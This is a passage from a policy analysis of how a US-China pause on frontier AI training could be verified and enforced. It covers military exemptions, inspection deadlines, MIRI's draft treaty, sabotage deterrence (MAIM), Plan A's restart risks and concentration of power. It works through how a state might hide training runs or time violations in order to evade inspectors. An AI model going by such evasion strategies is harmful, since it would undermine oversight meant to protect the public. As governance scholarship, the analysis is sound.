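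The Soviet biological weapons program was the worst failure. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans such weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and at about the same time greatly expanded its secret program, partly under a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

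That history should lower expectations of informants. An earlier example in this reference assumed that each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. Estimates of the Soviet program's staff run to 30,000 or more. If one important defector emerged from 30,000 people over 16 years, each person's chance of defecting was about one in 480,000 a year. At that rate, a secret data center with 500 staff would have a 0.1% chance of exposure each year, compared with over 99% under the earlier assumption. The comparison is partly unfair, because many Soviet employees knew only their own task and almost none could travel, while AI researchers change jobs, publish and go abroad. The true rate for a Chinese or American state project probably lies between the two, but an agreement should not depend on the 1% assumption.

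AI differs from these cases in several ways. Inspectors could watch a missile being cut in half, but a copy of a deleted model may survive on a disk elsewhere. The INF Treaty also reduced both sides to zero missiles of the types it covered, so it didn't matter that the Soviet Union had started with more than twice as many. No agreement can return AI to zero, which is why the starting gap between the two countries causes so much trouble. Private companies own most of the relevant equipment and use it for ordinary business, so inspections would disrupt far more people than they did at a missile factory. The greatest difference is how fast AI changes. Better algorithms make existing chips more dangerous, whereas a missile built in 1987 was no more dangerous in 1990.

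AI also has an advantage for verification, because large training runs depend on chips that inspectors can count, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can resemble a brewery. In this respect, a limit on large runs is closer to nuclear arms control than to the ban on biological weapons, though small-scale AI research is closer to the biological case.

### Armies, spies and secret data centers

Both governments will want to exempt their military and intelligence systems. A full exemption would be easy to negotiate but would make the agreement largely ineffective, because the most dangerous work would move from companies to the military. A military site with 50,000 H100s running at 40% utilization could complete a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours.

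Military and civilian AI are also hard to separate. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China has had a policy of integrating civilian and military technology for years. An exemption for "military work" could therefore cover most frontier developers in both countries once their governments gave them military contracts.

IAEA safeguards show the risk of exempting military uses from inspection. They let a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than bombs, mainly to power submarines. No country has yet withdrawn enriched uranium this way, but Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines has made the gap a practical problem. Inspectors would need another way to show that fuel on a secret vessel has not been used to make a weapon.

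Narrower exemptions could protect real secrets while keeping the limits meaningful:

| Exemption | What stays secret | What the rival can still check | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole military sites | Everything | Nothing | One large site can break every limit |
| A small equal quota of chips | Everything on those chips | That no other chips are missing | 100 H100s take ten months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but armies will want many more |
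| Contents of the work | Code, data, targets and plans | Number of chips, power and connections | Inspectors have to come close to sensitive places |
| Use of finished models, but no large training | Missions and results | That chips lack the fast links training needs | Finished models may themselves do AI research |

The best starting point would combine the last two. Each military could run any permitted models and keep the contents secret, but its chips would count towards the national total and sit in small groups without fast connections. Training above the threshold would have to take place at a site where inspectors could monitor it. A military could still use AI to plan supplies or read satellite images, as it does today, but it would give up building a model more capable than any civilian one.

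This would not satisfy officials who expect the most capable model to determine who wins a war, and no inspection arrangement can satisfy them. If leaders in either country share that expectation, they will want the exemption for the very training that the agreement forbids.

The agreement in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions doesn't help with a slowdown, because it concerns how armed forces use AI and not how capable the models become. It would also be very hard to verify, because software can show that someone pressed a button but not whether they had time to think. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on the Lima accord with an official dialogue about military AI. Such a dialogue could reduce accidents. It would also bring defense officials into talks that trade officials now lead, where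 no one else could promise access to a military site.

Countries have some reason to fear that inspectors will spy on them. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather information for itself. In a data center, an inspector might copy a model worth billions of dollars by plugging in one device. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem with rules called managed access. In a challenge inspection, which a country can request when it suspects another of a specific violation, the host may cover equipment, switch off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. No country has requested a challenge inspection in the nearly 30 years since the convention took effect, so these rules remain untested in the cases where suspicion is greatest.

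AI inspectors could go further by bringing nothing in and taking out only a few agreed numbers, such as the count of chips and the number of hours not accounted for in the records. The host would supply measuring instruments in pairs. The inspectors would randomly choose one of each pair to use and take the other apart, so the host couldn't tamper with either without risking discovery. Guards from both countries would watch the room.

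Secret data centers that exist before an agreement need a different rule. A government that has one when it signs must either declare it and admit to having hidden it, or break the agreement from the start. The agreement could give both countries a few months to declare such sites without explanation or penalty. With a longer period, governments would declare more chips, but a dishonest government could use the time to move them. After the deadline, any large undeclared site would be a violation whatever its use, so neither country would have to prove what the other's intelligence service had been computing there.

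## Answering violations, handling countries that stay out, and ending a pause

An AI agreement may fail even if inspectors find a violation in time, because governments still have to decide what to do about it. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA examine two suspected nuclear waste sites. It tested its first bomb in 2006, so diplomats had 13 years to try threats, offers and new agreements. If a country breaks an AI agreement, governments may have only months to respond.

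### From suspicion to response

The usual order is to question the suspect, inspect the site, assess the evidence together, impose penalties and, if these steps fail, release the other parties from their own limits. MIRI's draft treaty sets deadlines for the early steps. An accused country must acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. An accuser that isn't satisfied with the answer can ask the executive council for an inspection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft terms, the host has 24 hours to open the site, and during that time foreign officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.

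The searches should keep the host from moving its chips, since 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 servers that weigh more than 100 kg each. They do much less to keep the host from removing a trained model, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and could be sent elsewhere before any official arrives.

In this example, the United States and China have both paused, and one of them (the host) starts a secret training run with 10,000 H100s. The host's breakout time is 180 days. The other country (the accuser) needs 60 days to restart its own program and cancel the advantage. Both countries have given up their vetoes over inspections, and the council decides within two days.

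| Date in 2028 | Event | Days until breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The secret run begins | 180 |
| 1 June | Satellite images and an informant point to the site | 88 |
| 2 June | The accuser sends a question | 87 |
| 7 June | The host answers that the building is a cold store | 82 |
| 8 June | The accuser requests an inspection | 81 |
| 10 June | The council orders one | 79 |
| 11 June | The host refuses entry | 78 |
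| 25 June | A joint technical panel finds that the site is probably training a model | 64 |
| 29 June | Last day on which the accuser can restart in time | 60 |
| 28 August | Breakout | 0 |

The accuser has four days to spare, so it would restart too late if the panel took one more week. If the informant came forward in July, the deadline would already have passed. The MIRI draft gives both countries vetoes, so the host could stop the process on 8 June.

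Acting faster increases the risk of punishing an innocent country. Suppose one in 20 flagged sites contains a violation, guilty hosts refuse inspection 90% of the time, and honest hosts refuse 10% of the time, perhaps to protect military secrets. A refusal then raises the chance of a violation from 5% to only 32%. If the panel also finds heat and power readings five times as likely at an AI site as elsewhere, the chance rises to 70%. That is enough to justify stopping chip shipments, but a missile strike would still have a 30% chance of hitting an innocent site.

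Iraq shows how much harm a wrong assessment can do. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons of mass destruction, although UN inspectors had returned four months earlier and found no stockpiles. Iraq had none, but its years of obstruction had made its denials hard to believe.

The best way to reconcile speed with caution is to take early steps that governments can reverse:

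| Evidence | Response | Can governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| An unsatisfactory answer | More monitoring of the host's declared sites | Yes |
| A refused inspection | No more chip shipments; the accuser prepares its computers and staff for a restart | Yes |
| A finding that a violation is probable | Sanctions, and limited release from the training cap | Only in part, since nobody can untrain a model |
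| A confirmed violation that continues | Seizure or destruction of the chips | No |

In the example, preparations that begin on 11 June might cut the restart from 60 days to 30. The accuser could then wait until 29 July to decide, more than a month after the panel reports. If inspectors entered in the meantime and found only frozen fish, the accuser would have lost little.

The agreement could also release the accuser only partly from its limits. The secret run could use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days, some 60 times the draft's limit, so the agreement could let the accuser train up to that amount until inspectors gain access. This would remove most of the cheater's advantage without ending the agreement, but it would add a second dangerous training run. That makes sense if the main fear is a rival's dominance, but not if it is that people lose control of AI, because a second run increases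 that danger for everyone.

### Enforcement in the MIRI draft

MIRI, which fears loss of control most, includes no such release in its draft. A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. These terms would hinder a country that leaves to race, but they give an honest country no quick way to respond to a cheater. General treaty law allows a country to suspend an agreement that another party has seriously broken. The United States suspended the INF Treaty on these grounds six months before its withdrawal took effect.

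MIRI's draft agreement relies on pressure and, as a last resort, force. Its executive council can order extra monitoring, require a violator to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. Any party may take these actions against a member or non-member if it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, that party should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

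*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) points to precedents for each level of pressure, from the closer inspections that Iran accepted in 2015 to the UN sanctions on North Korea. But sanctions didn't make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Force may destroy equipment but also end the inspections that would show what remains. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could then no longer verify the country's stock of highly enriched uranium.

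The terms would work worst against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Each can veto Security Council sanctions, and a council that decides by consensus can't condemn either one without its consent. A nuclear power whose data centers had been attacked would probably give little weight to the promise not to retaliate. The credible penalties between these two countries are the ones each can impose alone, such as withholding chips or resuming its own program.

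### Countries that never sign

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave other countries free to continue developing advanced AI. Scher and colleagues expect that, without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. MIRI argues that a coalition can prevent this even if some countries don't join, provided it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing.

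Member countries would get supervised computing for permitted uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and money toward monitoring costs. Countries outside the coalition would lose access to chips and chipmaking machines, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Members' citizens could not fund, teach or work on forbidden research anywhere, and those who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work. A center founded in 1994 paid Soviet weapons scientists to do safer work so that they had less reason to sell their knowledge.

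This plan is convincing for a country that has few chips and buys them all from the coalition, but much less convincing in three other cases.

China's own chips matter most. If China stayed out, it would keep the chips it already has and could add Huawei's output. One year of that output could complete a training run at the MIRI draft's limit within hours. The coalition could keep China behind the frontier, but it couldn't keep China below the limit. MIRI accepts that China has to be a founding member. If China joins, its factories become a second source of chips for outsiders, and the United States has to trust China to enforce the same export ban.

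Chips already sold to countries that stay out are another gap. MIRI expects these stocks to shrink as chips fail and become obsolete, but if algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, the gains would more than make up for the losses. The plan therefore depends much more on slowing research than on waiting for chips to wear out.

The third problem is neutral countries that host large data centers. American companies are building a campus in the United Arab Emirates with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough for about four million H100s. A host that left the coalition might seize such a site. The owners could withhold repairs and software, but the chips might still run long enough to train a very capable model. An agreement would be safer if it limited how many chips any one host could hold and let the owners disable them remotely. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility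 for Political Feasibility*, objects that planners too often treat such countries as convenient locations. Hosts and suppliers such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would bargain over technology, exemptions and security guarantees, and might demand a lot in return.

Middle powers could also build frontier AI together, as *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues, although the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute. They would have more reason to try if the coalition gave them neither influence nor access.

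### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect states to restrain one another by threats, with or without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If only one state had superintelligence, it might be able to disarm or dominate every other state. Its rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. Because each state expects to be sabotaged, none tries to become the only one with superintelligence.

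The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it finishes, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. To keep the standoff stable, states would discuss which activities they would not tolerate, agree on the steps of escalation, avoid fortifying their projects, and let others verify what they are doing.

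Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable signal. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on red lines (thresholds that trigger a strong response). One thought that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it is connected to the danger it stands for.

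Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, where AI systems build their successors without people. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested where that line is. But the automation of research is gradual and hard to see from outside, unlike a sudden national blackout. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a foreign government would struggle to say which further step justified an attack.

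Rivals also need enough time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by David Abecassis of MIRI that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections are for months or years. That would be long enough for states that were already watching closely, but the margin shrinks as the world's stock of chips grows.

Hidden or dispersed projects are harder still to deter. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that the standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have poor security, and that chip supply chains are fragile. Their argument holds for a site with 100,000 chips but is doubtful for ten sites of 1,000, and destroying a data center does not remove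 copies of a finished model stored elsewhere. If companies greatly improved their cybersecurity, states could threaten only missile strikes, a situation *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state whose project is sabotaged loses little more than if it had given the project up, so it would keep racing unless failure were almost certain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage takes money and time away from research, so the threat slows even a state determined to race. This is a good argument that sabotage can cause delay, but a weaker one that it can prevent the race.

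The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Rehman and colleagues fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) asks how a state would respond to an attack on its AI infrastructure, and whether companies and scientists would become lawful targets. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence creates these risks and that MAIM's rules would reduce them. They are right that states could attack without such a doctrine, but describing attacks as self-defense may make leaders more willing to order them.

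Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. The same reasons make the threat of an attack less believable. MAIM would therefore be a poor substitute for inspections. It is most useful as a reason to accept them, which is also how Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will develop.

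### Why the end of a pause is dangerous

A pause with a fixed end date gives each side more reason to cheat as that date approaches. A side that cheats early risks losing years of cooperation, while one that cheats in the last month risks almost nothing because the limits are about to end anyway. Each side can foresee this and may cheat earlier to get ahead of the other.

A secret program also becomes more valuable once large training runs are legal again. Suppose a country secretly continues research at a fifth of normal speed during a three-year pause. It ends the pause about seven months ahead, as much as the American lead today, and can then use its discoveries in its largest data centers without arousing suspicion.

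Unused chips make the restart faster for everyone. This is the main difficulty with Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. From about 2030 they would hold back software progress while the supply of chips continued to grow, because larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates what would happen if the deal then collapsed, using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast.

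| Year of collapse | Compute compared with 2030 | Time for progress that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 times | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100 times | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 times | about 14 hours |

These figures are extrapolated far from a rough estimate, but even a tenth of the effect would leave inspectors little time. Under Plan A, companies would also publish algorithms that the agreement forbids them to use, so a violator could adopt all of them at once.

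The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China each be able to destroy the other's data centers. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working unless China kept sending them coded permission. Chinese data centers would be in Canada under the same conditions. If either country broke the deal, the other would shut down and destroy the violator's data centers, and would expect to lose its own.

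Forethought doubts that leaders would go through with it. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because each side would be left with chips from before the deal, and China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems might eventually order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then ruin both economies before anyone had checked it.

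The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a country might use this power for other purposes. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips. The essay also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying chips. At one point in the scenario, the two presidents resolve a disagreement over a new training method by bargaining and threatening each other. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the current situation and invited better proposals.

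Forethought leans towards the reverse policy: stop building chips and factories, and let software improve slowly. Fewer idle chips would make a collapse less sudden, and governments could allow more chips later if software proved too hard to control. But secret projects can copy algorithms much more easily than data centers. For a short pause that starts soon, limiting new chips seems safer, because building a data center later is far easier than persuading an owner to destroy one.

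### Ways to resume

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged increases | The training limit rises one step at a time, after evidence that the last step was safe | The parties may disagree about the evidence |
| Simultaneous restart | All limits end on the same day | Hidden work and unused chips pay off at once |
| Restart under inspection | Training resumes, but inspectors continue to check chips and large runs | Inspectors may see more valuable secrets |
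| Joint development | The parties build the next models together at shared sites | One party may copy the work and continue alone |

Raising the limit in stages is the best default because it leaves time to find mistakes. If the limit tripled every six months, it would take seven steps, or three and a half years, to rise from 10²⁴ to more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Tenfold steps would take only 18 months, but each new model would go further beyond those already tested. The parties should set the conditions for each step in advance and lower the limit again if tests go badly. Without a known final date, a party would also find it harder to time a violation for the end of the pause.

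Safety is the hardest condition to define. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, broad agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Meeting them could take decades, and a country that expects to benefit from AI may call the evidence sufficient long before its rival does. Approval by independent scientists from several countries would help, but neither great power is likely to let them overrule it.

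A simultaneous restart is attractive because it treats everyone equally and requires no judgment about safety. Because it skips that judgment, it is suitable only if the pause has already achieved its purpose. Inspections should continue after the restart, when an undeclared site would be most useful to its owner.

Joint development would reduce the fear that a rival is secretly ahead. MIRI's list also includes a globally monitored AI project. Plan A would instead have separate companies in several countries advance slowly under a verified agreement, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Separate developers can check one another's work for mistakes. A single project needs fewer inspectors but gives enormous power to whoever controls it. Shared research could also give both governments a very efficient algorithm that each could run secretly on its own computers.

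### Concentration of power

Whoever has the power to stop a dangerous project can also use it to protect themselves. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China start as the only members of the executive council, which can amend the treaty without the other parties' consent. A smaller country that left would have to surrender its large clusters and could still face attack. The council may be able to shut down chips remotely, and inspectors may track where former AI researchers live and work. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council is faster and fairly reflects who leads in AI. But it would also let two rivals decide how much AI other countries, such as Brazil and India, could have.

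Inspection can become surveillance of ordinary people too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A gives governments physical access to what most AI systems read and write. According to the essay, the plan guarantees full privacy for computing equal to only 100,000 H100s, while up to 100 billion, a million times as many, could run without that protection. If companies, doctors and political parties all worked through AI, a government could learn almost anything about them. Narrower checks, such as power meters and fingerprints of network data, would reveal much less.

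Companies could also gain power. If regulators licensed only a few developers and banned new open-weight models, those developers would face little competition. The author who replied to the essay said Plan A was meant to prevent this by spreading frontier AI among more companies and countries and making research public. He thought the plan would still work with open-weight models and much more private computing.

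Another commenter argued that any such plan has a close variant without the safeguards, and that the governments in charge would prefer that variant. The danger is real, but racing creates it too, since the winner might gain the same power with no inspectors. An agreement could reduce the danger by giving inspection, judgment and punishment to separate bodies, and by letting emergency powers expire unless a wider group of countries renewed them. Smaller countries have the most leverage before they sign, while the coalition still needs their factories, power stations and consent to inspections.
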